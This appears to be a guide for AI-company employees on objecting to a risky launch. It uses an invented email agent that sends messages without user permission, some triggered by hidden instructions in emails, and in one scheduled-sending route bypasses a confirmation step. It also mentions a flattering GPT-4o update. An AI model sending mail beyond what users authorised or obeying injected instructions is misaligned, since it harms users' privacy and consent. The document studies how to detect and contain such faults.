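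In the conversation, the objector should state the observation, the harm and the evidence separately. In the email-agent example, the observation is that the agent sent 6 messages without permission in 400 test tasks. The harm is that a user's private information could reach the wrong person. The evidence is whatever connects the two, including the assumption that real mailboxes resemble the test, and the objector should say how sure they are of that connection. The lead could dismiss a general claim that the agent is unsafe by finding one mistake in it, but if the parts are separate, the lead still has to deal with the rest after correcting the mistake.

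The next step is to ask what the team already knows. The objector has to ask sincerely, because the answer may settle the matter. If the lead replies that the team found and fixed the same fault last week, both sides avoid a dispute, and the objector can ask to see the new result.

If the concern remains, the objector should request one specific change. MedPro, which publishes guidance on risk management for healthcare providers, describes a five-step statement for clinicians: open the discussion, state the concern, describe the problem, offer a solution and obtain agreement. People tend to leave out the last two steps when they are nervous. It is better to ask for the one change that would most reduce the harm than to list eight demands, because the team could accept the three easiest and report that it has responded to the feedback.

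Finally, the two should agree on a date for an answer, early enough to leave time for escalation. If the launch is nine days away, an answer in three days leaves six to escalate. A short message afterward can confirm what they agreed, while a full memo can wait until it is clear that they disagree.

### Wording that people can accept

In three studies published in 2012, Ethan Burris found that managers saw employees who challenged existing practice as more threatening and less loyal than those who supported it. They also rated the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas. An objection to a launch is a challenge however politely it is worded, so the objector can't avoid this reaction entirely, but can reduce it by linking the request to something the team already wants. The team building the email agent presumably wants users to trust the agent with their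 mail, and a confirmation step would help with that.

Issue selling is the research term for how employees get senior managers to pay attention to a problem. In 2001, Jane Dutton and colleagues analysed 82 managers' accounts of such attempts and found that managers thought about how to present an issue, whom to involve and when to raise it. Doing this well required knowing the people, the local customs and the organisation's goals. An outsider to a team knows less about these, which is another reason to consult someone who has worked with the lead. However, the managers were explaining their own successes and failures, and their explanations may be wrong. Earlier work on issue selling, summarised by Milliken and colleagues, found that before raising an issue, employees look for signs that top management will listen.

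Engineers sell issues too. A machine learning researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues worried that a project to identify people from their faces could lead to bias and surveillance. He told management this, but also argued that the team was too understaffed for identification and should do the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Management agreed. But an argument about staffing no longer holds once the company hires more people. An objector can mention cost or reputation, but should also state the safety concern plainly, so that nobody later thinks the problem was only the budget.

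Tone affects how people take a challenge. In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, nurses and midwives found a challenge more acceptable and less uncomfortable when the speaker was accommodating. In a related study, *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, recipients described speakers as stressed, frustrated and anxious, and said this affected their own reactions. An objector who has just worked out that a product could send thousands of unwanted messages a day may well be all three, and could reasonably wait until the next morning to call. They should still say outright, however calmly, that they think the launch should wait.

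### Turning a clash of opinion into a test

If the lead thinks the agent is now safe and the objector disagrees, it is more useful for each to predict the result of a particular test than to spend nine days arguing. They can also say, before anyone runs the test, what result would change their mind. If both predict the same result, the test can't settle the disagreement. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had this weakness, since users were likely to approve of flattery whether or not the update was safe.

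An obvious test for the email agent is to fix the fault and rerun the 400 tasks. If the true failure rate is *p* and failures are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to a launch with 500,000 tasks a day.

| True failure rate after the fix | Unauthorised messages a day | Chance that 400 test tasks show no failure |
|---|---|---|
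| 1.5% (the fix did nothing) | 7,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 2,500 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 67% |

A clean rerun would be strong evidence that the fix had done something, because an unchanged agent would almost never pass. It would not show that the agent was ready for 50,000 users, since an agent that sent 500 unauthorised messages a day would pass two times out of three. To rule out a failure rate above *p* with 95% confidence, a team needs about 3/*p* tasks without a failure, or about 3,000 tasks for a rate of 0.1%. The lead and the objector therefore have to agree on a tolerable rate before they choose the size of the test. Running 3,000 tasks may take one night if the team can automate them, but if people have to check each one by hand, a small first release with close monitoring may be the only practical way to get the data.

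The choice of tasks matters as much as the number. If the lead says the original testers picked unusually hard cases, the two can draw a new sample from ordinary mailboxes whose owners have agreed to take part. The lead should then expect almost no failures and the objector about six in 400, so the result would contradict at least one of their predictions. They should also agree on what counts as a failure, because otherwise they will argue about whether to count errors such as a duplicate meeting reply.

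If both teams accept that the rate is 0.1% and disagree only about whether 500 messages a day is tolerable, no test will settle the disagreement, and the question should go to whoever owns the decision.

### Pressing harder if the team does not respond

The lead may listen politely and then do nothing. Aviation and medicine teach a technique for this called graded assertion, in which the speaker starts mildly and gets firmer until the listener responds. Pilots needed it because junior crew members tend to speak indirectly. *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (Fischer and Orasanu, 1999) describes four studies of flight crews in which first officers mostly hinted at their concerns while captains gave commands, even when the risk was high.

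Failing to press a concern can have serious consequences. Before a 2009 plane crash, the first officer did not press the captain about continuing the approach while the two struggled with flaps that had extended unevenly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US accident investigators responded by recommending exercises in which first officers practise voicing concerns assertively and captains learn to support them.

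An objector can avoid hinting by stating a view and then asking about it: "I don't think this should launch until the user has to confirm every message. What am I missing?" Hints fail because the listener can ignore them without appearing to refuse. If the objector only asks "Have you thought about consent?", the lead can answer "yes" and move on. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, counted only direct challenges to a doctor as speaking up, reasoning that questions and suggestions are easier to make but also easier to dismiss.

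Under the two-challenge rule, a person whose safety concern gets no adequate response states it a second time. If the response is still inadequate, they go to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up. *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also requires anyone who receives a challenge to acknowledge it, and anyone who goes up the chain to tell the whole team that they have done so.

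In a related method called CUS, the speaker says "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", and finally "this is a safety issue", giving reasons each time. AHRQ advises notifying a supervisor if nobody acknowledges the safety issue. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* says the method works best when everyone in the organisation recognises the phrases, and MedPro advises saving them for urgent situations. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) describes a similar sequence called ARCC: ask a question, request a change, state a concern, and use the chain of command.

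These methods need some adjustment at an AI developer. Unlike a nurse, who sees the same patient as the surgeon and may have seconds to act, an objector sees only part of the evidence and usually has days. The second challenge can therefore come on the date the two sides agreed for an answer. Few engineers will recognise "I am uncomfortable" as a code, so the objector should say what they will do next. They might say, "I still think this is unsafe, for the reasons I gave on Monday. If we can't agree by tomorrow, I'll take it to launch review, and I'll copy you in."

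Trials of speaking-up training have had mixed results. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) describes a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthesiologists. Of these, 35 attended a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 attended it afterward. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each did something the participant should challenge. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to any of the three responses, although an experiment of this size could miss a moderate effect.

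In an earlier simulation study, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthesiologists the two-challenge rule and did find an improvement. The researchers had told participants to expect opportunities to practise speaking up, which probably helped. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 programmes in healthcare, including both of these, and found no consistent benefit. An older review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, includes two studies in which trainees spoke up more after training and three in which more participants felt able to.

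Training staff to speak up may achieve little if the workplace discourages it. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, attribute the disappointing results of such training to unsupportive professional and organisational cultures. Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'*, describe the gains reported in earlier reviews as modest, uneven and hard to sustain.

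A friendlier listener may not be enough either. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) had a senior anaesthesiologist make wrong decisions in front of trainees while acting in either a hierarchical or an inclusive manner. The manner made no significant difference to how likely the trainees were to speak up. Some of the engineers surveyed by Widder and colleagues even found a friendly boss harder to challenge.

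There is much less evidence on whether speaking up improves outcomes. *Investigating voice in action teams* reviewed 26 studies, nearly all from healthcare and aviation. Only three examined whether speaking up contributed to some other result, while the rest tried to explain why people speak up. In one programme reviewed by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, serious incidents and near misses fell markedly after training, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Nobody has shown that using the two-challenge rule makes an AI launch safer. However, the rule takes almost no effort to try, and the anaesthesiologists in Raemer's experiment said a set formula was one of the things that helped them speak up.

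### The first conversation about the email agent

In the invented example, the objector has nine days. They read the launch plan, ask a colleague to check the arithmetic, and write to the product lead:

> I saw that the agent sent 6 messages without permission in 400 test tasks. If real use is like the test, that would be about 7,500 a day at full launch, and some could contain private information. I only have the summary, so I may be missing something. Is this the version you plan to ship? Could we talk for 20 minutes today?

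The lead agrees to a call and has a good answer. The figures come from a three-week-old version, and the testers deliberately chose difficult tasks, including emails with hidden instructions telling the agent to reply. Since then, engineers have added a confirmation step in ordinary software outside the model, so the model can't bypass it. When they reran the six failed tasks, the agent stopped and asked the user every time. The lead adds that many users now rely on browser extensions that send mail with no confirmation, so a delay would leave them with something worse.

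The objector should concede most of this. The estimate of 7,500 messages depended on an old version and on tasks harder than real ones, so it no longer holds. The point about browser extensions is also reasonable, but it supports launching a safe agent more than launching this one in nine days.

The six reruns show only that the confirmation step works in the cases that led the team to build it, so the objector asks whether it also covers forwarded messages, calendar replies and scheduled messages. The lead is sure about the first two but unsure about scheduled messages, because a different group wrote that feature.

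This gives them a much better test than another 400 tasks. The confirmation step is ordinary software, so an engineer can try to send a message without the user's approval through every route available to the agent. The objector predicts that scheduled messages will get through, and the lead predicts that they won't. A single unauthorised message would prove the objector right. If every route is closed, the objector will withdraw the objection.

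The objector makes one request, that the team turn off scheduled sending at launch if the feature fails the test. The lead agrees to report the result in three days. The objector also wonders whether users who see ten confirmation requests a day will start approving them without reading them. That is a fair worry, but the team can measure how often this happens during a staged rollout, and raising it as a condition now would add a second request.

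The lead might instead say the team has looked into it and everything is fine, without giving a version number or a test result. The objector should then repeat the concern and ask for the specific document that would answer it. If nothing has arrived by the agreed date, the objector will have made two clear challenges with six days remaining, and the lead will already know escalation comes next.

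### When to skip this conversation

If there is real reason to suspect concealment, the objector should go first to a function independent of the owning team, because telling the people responsible would give them a chance to alter the records. A missing test result is weak evidence of concealment, since teams forget to upload things. Deleting a failed result after seeing it, or telling reviewers that a test passed when it did not, is much stronger evidence.

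Fear of retaliation is also a good reason to skip the conversation if the fear has a specific basis. The lead may have punished someone for an earlier objection, or threatened to use their influence over the objector's next promotion. General nervousness is harder to interpret. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people more easily recall information that confirms their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. But some of the danger is real. After a participant in the study by Widder and colleagues raised an ethical concern, a director told him that his career in that field was "pretty much over". An objector who can't tell whether their fear is justified can describe the situation to someone outside both teams before approaching the lead.

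When time is short, the objector should usually keep the conversation brief. If the email agent were due to launch tomorrow morning, the objector could write to the lead and to launch review in the same message, asking for a hold until the team had tested scheduled sending. The lead would learn of the objection when everyone else did, which avoids most of the resentment that going around colleagues can cause. If the agent were already sending people's private messages, the objector should first alert whoever could switch it off and then tell the lead.

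## What should be written down, and where?

If the objector and the owning team still disagree by the date they set for an answer, the objector should write a memo before taking the matter further. One page is usually enough. If the team has fixed the fault, two lines in the launch file naming the fault and the version that fixed it are enough.

A memo lets whoever decides on the launch act on the objector's exact claim instead of someone's summary of it. Google's reviewers of Bard put their conclusion in a document that their director could edit. An objector's conclusion is safer in a separate memo, under their own name, that others can respond to but not edit.

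A memo also prevents later disputes about who knew what. In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.2 million US cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated why GM had taken years to act. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes his finding that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify any decision-maker. Some employees told him they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Valukas treated that belief as an urban myth, according to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, but he could find no clear record of who had attended many of the meetings.

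If the company later punishes the objector, a dated memo can prove that the objection came first and which managers had received it, but not why the company acted, which is still disputed in Beiermeister's case.

### What goes in the memo

A written concern should start with the launch, its date and the change the objector wants, because busy people may not read to the end. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2009 presentation that GM's chief executive may have seen. It mentioned the ignition problem only on a back-up slide about a new key design, which was presented as a way to reduce warranty costs.

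The observations come next, each with its source, so that a reader can check them in the test log. Inferences belong in a separate paragraph that says how sure the objector is of them. The objector doesn't need to know the cause of a fault to report it. After the recall, NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, made GM agree in a *Consent Order* (2014) not to postpone a recall meeting merely because it had not yet found a defect's precise cause or a remedy.

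The memo should then describe the likely harm and cite any rule the launch would break. If the objector has found no such rule, they should write that too, so the reader knows the question is one of judgement.

The written concern should state the owning team's reply in words the team accepts. The objector can send the team's lead a draft, ask for corrections to the paragraph on the reply within a day, and use the lead's version. If the lead doesn't answer, the objector can quote the lead's last written message and note that the lead has not confirmed it. A decision-maker who trusts the account of the other team's position is more likely to trust the rest.

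The memo also needs a place to record the decision, the reasons for it and who made it. A vague request for someone to take charge may not produce a decision. A senior GM lawyer asked a vice president to be the "champion" of the investigation into airbags that had not deployed. According to ABA Journal, the vice president took this to mean removing roadblocks and finding resources. If the decision comes in a meeting or a call, the objector can write to the decision-maker the same day: "I understood that you decided to launch with scheduled sending on, because the fix is two weeks away. Please correct me if that's wrong."

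The last item is any recorded dissent, a written disagreement kept with the decision it concerns. It is most useful if the objector states what would change their mind.

### The email-agent memo

In the invented example, suppose an engineer has tried to make the agent send mail without approval, and scheduled messages got through, as the objector predicted. The lead still wants to launch with scheduled sending on. Six days remain, and the objector writes this memo:

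> To: launch review. Copy: product lead, email agent. Date: 12 June.
>
> Request: The email agent is due to launch to 50,000 users on 18 June. Please turn off scheduled sending at launch, and leave it off until the confirmation step covers it. I don't object to launching the rest.
>
> Observations: On 12 June an engineer on the product team tried nine ways of making the release version send a message without the user's approval. The confirmation step blocked eight, but a scheduled message went out without approval (route test log, 12 June). An earlier version sent 6 messages without permission in 400 test tasks (test summary, 19 May). The team has rerun those six tasks on the release version, and the agent asked for approval each time. Nobody has rerun the other 394.
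>
> Inference: I expect some scheduled messages to go out without approval after launch. I can't estimate how many, because we don't know how often people will use the feature. The only failure rate we have for the whole product is the 1.5% from May. At 500,000 tasks a day, that would mean about 7,500 unauthorised messages a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 3,400 to 16,200. The release version should do much better. The testers also chose hard tasks, so real use may differ in either direction.
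>
> Likely harm: The agent could send private information to the wrong person, and the user could not take it back. Many errors would probably be minor, such as a duplicate reply. I haven't seen the text of the six messages.
>
> Rule: I have found no written requirement that covers scheduled messages, so I am asking for a decision about risk, not reporting a breach.
>
> The team's reply, in wording the product lead approved today: "The gap is real and we will close it by 2 July. We expect few people to schedule mail in the first two weeks, and the feature is a main reason customers want the agent. We think the risk is acceptable until then."
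>
> If scheduled sending stays on: Please release the agent to 1% of users first, which is 500 people and about 5,000 tasks a day. Please withdraw it if the sending log shows 25 unauthorised messages on the first day. Keep the release at 1% for a week, because many messages scheduled on the first day will go out later.
>
> Decision, reasons, name and date: for the decision-maker to complete by 15 June.
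>
> Dissent: If the agent launches to all users with scheduled sending on, I disagree with that decision and ask you to keep this memo with it. I will withdraw the objection if a repeat of the route test finds all nine routes closed.

The objector includes several facts that weaken the case, such as the successful reruns and the choice of hard tasks. The lead would have raised them anyway, and the request still holds because it depends mainly on the test of 12 June. The 7,500 figure is the most alarming number in the memo but the least relevant to the version about to launch. If the memo opened with it, the lead could answer that one point and appear to have answered the whole memo.

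### How far to trust the 7,500

The interval in the memo comes from the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual textbook formula when failures are few. If *p* is the share of failures among *n* tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 6 failures in 400 tasks, the limits are 0.69% and 3.23%, which give the range in the memo. The textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.3% to 2.7%. Its upper limit would be about 13,500 messages, which understates the worst plausible case.

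Both formulas account only for random sampling error, but the 400 tasks weren't a random sample of what users will do, because the testers looked for hard ones. Suppose 200 of the tasks were hard and produced all six failures, a rate of 3%, while the 200 ordinary tasks produced none. If only 5% of real tasks are hard, those tasks would cause about 750 unauthorised messages a day, a tenth of the original estimate.

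The true figure could be well above 750. Two hundred ordinary tasks without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, which could add another 7,000 messages a day. Learning that the tests were hard lowers the best guess a great deal but does little to rule out a bad result, which would require testing more ordinary tasks.

Real use can also be harder for the agent than any test. People keep years of contradictory mail, and one confusing mailing list could set off dozens of failures at once. After launch, strangers can write emails designed to trick this particular agent, and nobody can put those in a test set beforehand.

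### Conditions for going ahead anyway

The fallback conditions give the decision-maker a middle option between granting the request and ignoring it. They also lower the stakes of the disagreement, since the lead keeps the launch date and far fewer people face the risk. Offering a fallback up front may lead the company to take it instead of the main request. But once a company has refused the main request, it has little reason to wait for the objector to think of a second one.

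A threshold of 25 messages separates a bad agent from a good one because their expected results differ so much. The table compares those results, assuming failures are independent.

| True failure rate | Expected unauthorised messages in 5,000 tasks | Chance of reaching 25 | Messages a day at full launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (no improvement since May) | 75 | Almost certain | 7,500 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 53% | 2,500 |
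| 0.3% | 15 | 1% | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 5| Almost none | 500 |

An agent that sends an unauthorised message in 0.3% of tasks would almost always stay below the rollback threshold, even though it would send 1,500 of these messages a day at full launch. So staying below the threshold is a poor reason to release the agent to everyone, although crossing it is a good reason to withdraw the agent. The two teams need a stricter threshold for widening access. If they required fewer than 10 unauthorised messages in 5,000 tasks, an agent with a 0.1% rate would pass 97% of the time and one with a 0.3% rate would pass only 7% of the time.

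The threshold can fail if the team counts only complaints. If one affected user in five complains, an agent that sends 75 unauthorised messages will produce 15 complaints and stay in use. The team should compare the log of sent messages with the log of approvals. It should also lower the threshold if people use the agent less than expected, because even the May version would send only about 15 unauthorised messages in 1,000 tasks. A limit of 0.5% of tasks would adjust automatically.

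Someone with the authority to turn the agent off also has to be on duty. At the May rate, with steady use, the agent would reach 25 messages after about eight hours, so a team that didn't check the count until the next morning would let through roughly 50 more. Because one message containing a client's medical details matters more than 25 duplicate replies, the teams may want to agree that any serious disclosure triggers an immediate review.

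### Where to keep it

The memo belongs in the launch file or the company's approved system for launch decisions, where the next reviewer will look for it. Access should be limited to the people who need it, usually the decision-maker, the launch reviewers, the owning team's lead, the relevant safety staff and the objector. This is because a description of how to make an agent send mail without permission is useful to an attacker, and the test logs may contain personal data. If the objector can't get lasting access to the file, they should at least ask for confirmation of receipt that includes the date and the document's title.

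Corrections should go below the original text, each with its own date. If a new test closes the scheduled-sending gap, the objector should add that result and leave the old paragraph unchanged. Once there is a dispute, even an innocent edit can look like an attempt to change the record.

A chat thread is a bad place to keep the only record of a safety concern, because companies often delete chats automatically. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes Google's defense of the practice, which is that some messages resemble phone calls and were never meant to last. That is sensible for lunch plans, but an engineer may admit in the same chat that a safeguard doesn't work. When a chat contains something that bears on the launch, the objector should put the substance in the launch file and tell the other person they have done so.

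Automatic deletion becomes a legal problem when a company has a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. In antitrust litigation over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that the company had intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence. He approved an instruction allowing jurors to infer that the missing material would have hurt Google's case. In *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Edelman, a critic of Google, also cites two other federal judges. Amit Mehta wrote that the loss of chats might warrant sanctions, and Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable".

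In July 2026, news publishers asked a court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversation logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported. The allegation concerns users' conversations, not staff messages. But an employee whose company has told them to preserve documents for a case should stop deleting anything relevant, including their own drafts and chats.

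Objectors who fear that the company will lose or alter the memo may want to send a copy to a personal account. This is dangerous even when the fear is reasonable. The copy may breach a confidentiality agreement, and companies have dismissed staff over how they handled information, so a dispute about a product could become one about the objector's conduct. A personal account is also easier to break into, and a court may order its owner to search it. An objector who expects retaliation should talk to their own employment lawyer before copying anything.

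### What a lawyer's name on the message does

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege is an exception, so employees sometimes copy a lawyer on a sensitive message to try to protect it from disclosure. Google's "communicate with care" training advised employees to address a lawyer, mark the email as privileged and ask the lawyer a question, according to documents that 404 Media describes.

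A label doesn't make a message privileged. In *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in the authors' copyright case against OpenAI, Stein (2026) repeats the test federal courts in New York use. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the parties must intend it to be confidential and keep it so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice. A memo asking launch review to turn off a feature fails the last requirement, whoever is copied.

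In the same case, OpenAI withheld a Slack conversation in which staff discussed deleting data from Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books. Lawyers were among the participants. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over. She found that most of the messages contained no request for legal advice and that the only contribution from a lawyer was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) reproduces that part of her order. She rejected OpenAI's claims for most of the disputed documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

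But privilege does protect real legal advice, and OpenAI later won on that point. Its lawyers had told the authors that it deleted two sets of training data because it no longer used them. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had given up its privilege over the related legal discussions, partly by disclosing that reason. Stein overturned the ruling in February 2026. The reason alone revealed no legal advice, so it had never been privileged, and disclosing it did not give up privilege over the discussions. An objector can apply the same distinction. The fact that scheduled messages bypass the confirmation step is not privileged, even if a lawyer has discussed it, but a separate, confidential email asking the company's lawyer whether this breaks privacy law probably is.

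The objector should keep the facts in the launch file and send any legal question to the company's lawyer separately. That lawyer represents the company, not the employee, and the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company. If the objection is recorded only in an exchange with the lawyer, the company may be able to keep it out of a later case about how it treated the objector.

Courts do not always punish companies for overusing the "privileged" label. The US government accused Google of copying lawyers who never replied, and about 21,000 such emails were in dispute. The law firm Proskauer reported that the judge decided he lacked authority to sanction Google for this conduct before the lawsuit, but made it recheck any of the emails it had not already rechecked. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later admitted to marking emails as privileged just to show they were confidential,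 according to Edelman. Someone who only wants to limit who reads a memo can write "confidential" on it and restrict access to the file.

### How frankly to write

Companies understandably worry about frank writing because opponents quote it. Lawyers for New Mexico quoted Meta's internal messages about companion chatbots. In the copyright case, newly unsealed documents include a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". Abu-Fadel (2026) explains in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that the message helps The New York Times argue that AI products replace its journalism, though Turley may have been giving colleagues a useful warning about the market.

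An objector usually has only part of the evidence, which strengthens the case for caution. Suppose the objector wrote that the email agent "will leak medical records" and that its team "doesn't care about privacy". The first claim goes beyond the test results, and the second is a guess about other people's motives. Both would stay on file after the team fixed the fault, and a lawyer could quote them years later without mentioning the fix. The team would also have good reason to stop speaking openly to the objector.

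GM gave its engineers good advice on this in a 2008 presentation. It told them, "Be factual, not fantastic, in your writing," as quoted in The Hill's *GM to staff*, and listed words to avoid, including "Kevorkianesque" and "inferno". It also asked them to imagine how they would react if a major newspaper or television reported what they had said or done. According to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*, GM mentioned in the slides that recalls and government investigations were making headlines every week.

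But the presentation went well beyond banning exaggeration. Engineers were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". When the regulator, NHTSA (2014), announced its agreement with GM, it objected that the training had also discouraged "dangerous" and "safety related". Engineers don't need words like "inferno", but avoiding "defect" and "dangerous" makes it hard to warn anyone that a car is unsafe.

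It is hard to know how much harm this training did. GM staff classed the stalling cars as a "customer convenience" problem and failed to connect the switch with airbags that didn't deploy. Some of them had made that mistake years before the 2008 presentation, so the training can't have caused it. Still, bland wording makes such a mistake harder for the next reader to notice. The regulator, NHTSA, required new training that encouraged employees to discuss defects and their consequences, and that expressly rejected the earlier advice to dilute safety messages. Most of GM's obligations under the NHTSA order lasted three years, but this one had no end date. GM said its culture had changed and pointed to its new Speak Up for Safety programme.

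Caution and candour conflict less than they seem to, because an objector can serve both by stating what happened. "A scheduled message went out without the user's approval" tells the decision-maker what went wrong, and an opposing lawyer could not make it sound worse than it is. "This agent is a privacy disaster" is frank but tells the decision-maker almost nothing. A hedged version, such as "The agent has a condition with potential consent implications", is even less informative.

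If a manager or lawyer asks for changes to the memo, the objector should accept those that correct a fact, remove an insult or replace a legal conclusion with a description of what happened. The objector should not agree to remove the failed test, the request or the dissent. If someone insists, the objector can ask for the instruction in writing and offer to attach that person's reply to the memo instead.

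## Which safety and governance channels can take the objection?

If a memo to the team that owns the launch doesn't resolve the objection, an employee at a large AI developer usually has six other routes. From least to most formal, they are launch review, the safety function, a manager who oversees both teams, the compliance office or its hotline, the officer responsible for the safety framework, and a committee of the board.

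More formal channels don't always have more power to stop a launch. A compliance office usually can't stop one despite its written procedures, while a vice president in charge of both teams can do it with one message, even without a procedure.

| Route | What it can usually do | Objection it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch review | Attach conditions, ask for evidence, advise delay | The safeguards are inadequate |
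| Safety function | Run a new test; at some companies, hold the launch | The safeguards are inadequate and nobody has tested them properly |
| Shared manager | Change the plan, the date or the staffing | The risk is too high, although both teams accept the facts |
| Compliance office or hotline | Find out whether someone broke a rule, or whether the right person decided | The launch breaks a law or company rule |
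| Safety framework officer | Judge whether the company is following its framework | The launch breaks the framework |
| Board committee | Question executives and, at some companies, reverse them | Executives have accepted a severe risk, or are themselves the problem |

### What each route can decide

Launch reviewers can attach a condition to a launch they are already considering, so they suit an objection like the email-agent memo's request to switch off one feature. They are less useful if they have already approved the product or were never asked to review it.

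Safety staff can run a test that the owning team has not run. An objector should ask them early whether they can hold the launch or only advise, because this is often unclear. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index noted that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

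A shared manager is well placed to decide when both teams accept the facts but disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. Unlike a reviewer, the manager can also lend the team two more engineers if the email agent's fix is two weeks away because its own engineers are busy. The objector and the lead should go to the manager together if they can, with a memo that contains both positions. If the only manager they share is the chief executive, the objector's own manager can raise the matter with the lead's manager.

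Compliance staff are good at establishing whether someone broke a rule, but they are rarely qualified to judge whether a 0.3% failure rate is tolerable. The officer responsible for the safety framework knows the technology better but has a narrower role, because most products don't raise any questions under the framework.

A board committee is the right place for a complaint about the executives, or about a severe risk they have knowingly accepted. It is less suited to a dispute about one feature, because directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the executives. Some boards may also lack the power to act. The Future of Life Institute's graders noted that Meta's safety framework gives the board no specified power over deployment decisions.

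### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct is behaviour that breaks a law, a regulation or a company policy, such as fraud, harassment or the misuse of user data. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include insufficient mitigations for known risks, gaps in launch processes and weak rollout protocols.

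The second category is new. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety concerns only as violations of laws, regulations or company policies, so an employee who thought a launch was dangerous but within the rules had no obvious category to report it under.

Which process applies can depend on intent. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework among its examples of AI safety concerns. Whether a team faces an investigation for skipping a required test may therefore depend on whether it did so on purpose. An outsider seldom knows this, so the objector can report the missing test without guessing at the motive and let Compliance classify the report. OpenAI tells employees who are unsure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway.

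OpenAI prefers that employees raise AI safety concerns through normal business channels, including discussions about research, product development and launches, because resolving them takes a lot of context. That reason is fair for the email agent, since probably nobody in Compliance knows how scheduled sending works. But employees may go to Compliance at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that has run around the clock since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026).

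Compliance then reviews the concern with experts in the subject. They may conclude that it is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise, they may send it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review is meant to determine whether the right people are deciding "based on sufficient information", and OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation.

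Compliance doesn't rule on whether the product is safe, so an objector should report claims it can check. For example, instead of "This agent is unsafe", the objector could write "The person who approved this launch may not have seen the route test of 12 June", which Compliance can check in an afternoon.

The policy sets deadlines only for misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a report, then gathers documents and interviews people. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. For an AI safety concern, Compliance says it will tell the employee when the review has ended, but sets no date. The policy does not pause a launch during the review.

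OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, their disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is reasonable advice for someone who has lost an argument about risk, but a decision can meet this standard and still be bad, as the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update arguably was.

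### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, welcomed the publication in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). But it pointed out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that one of these broadly covers violations of law, company policies and the company's standards.

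Anthropic revised its RSP reporting policy in February 2026. Employees can now ask informally whether something might be a breach, but asking does not count as a report. A formal report has to go by email or through an anonymous hotline. The Responsible Scaling Officer normally handles it, though another leader can take the officer's place. The board receives quarterly updates.

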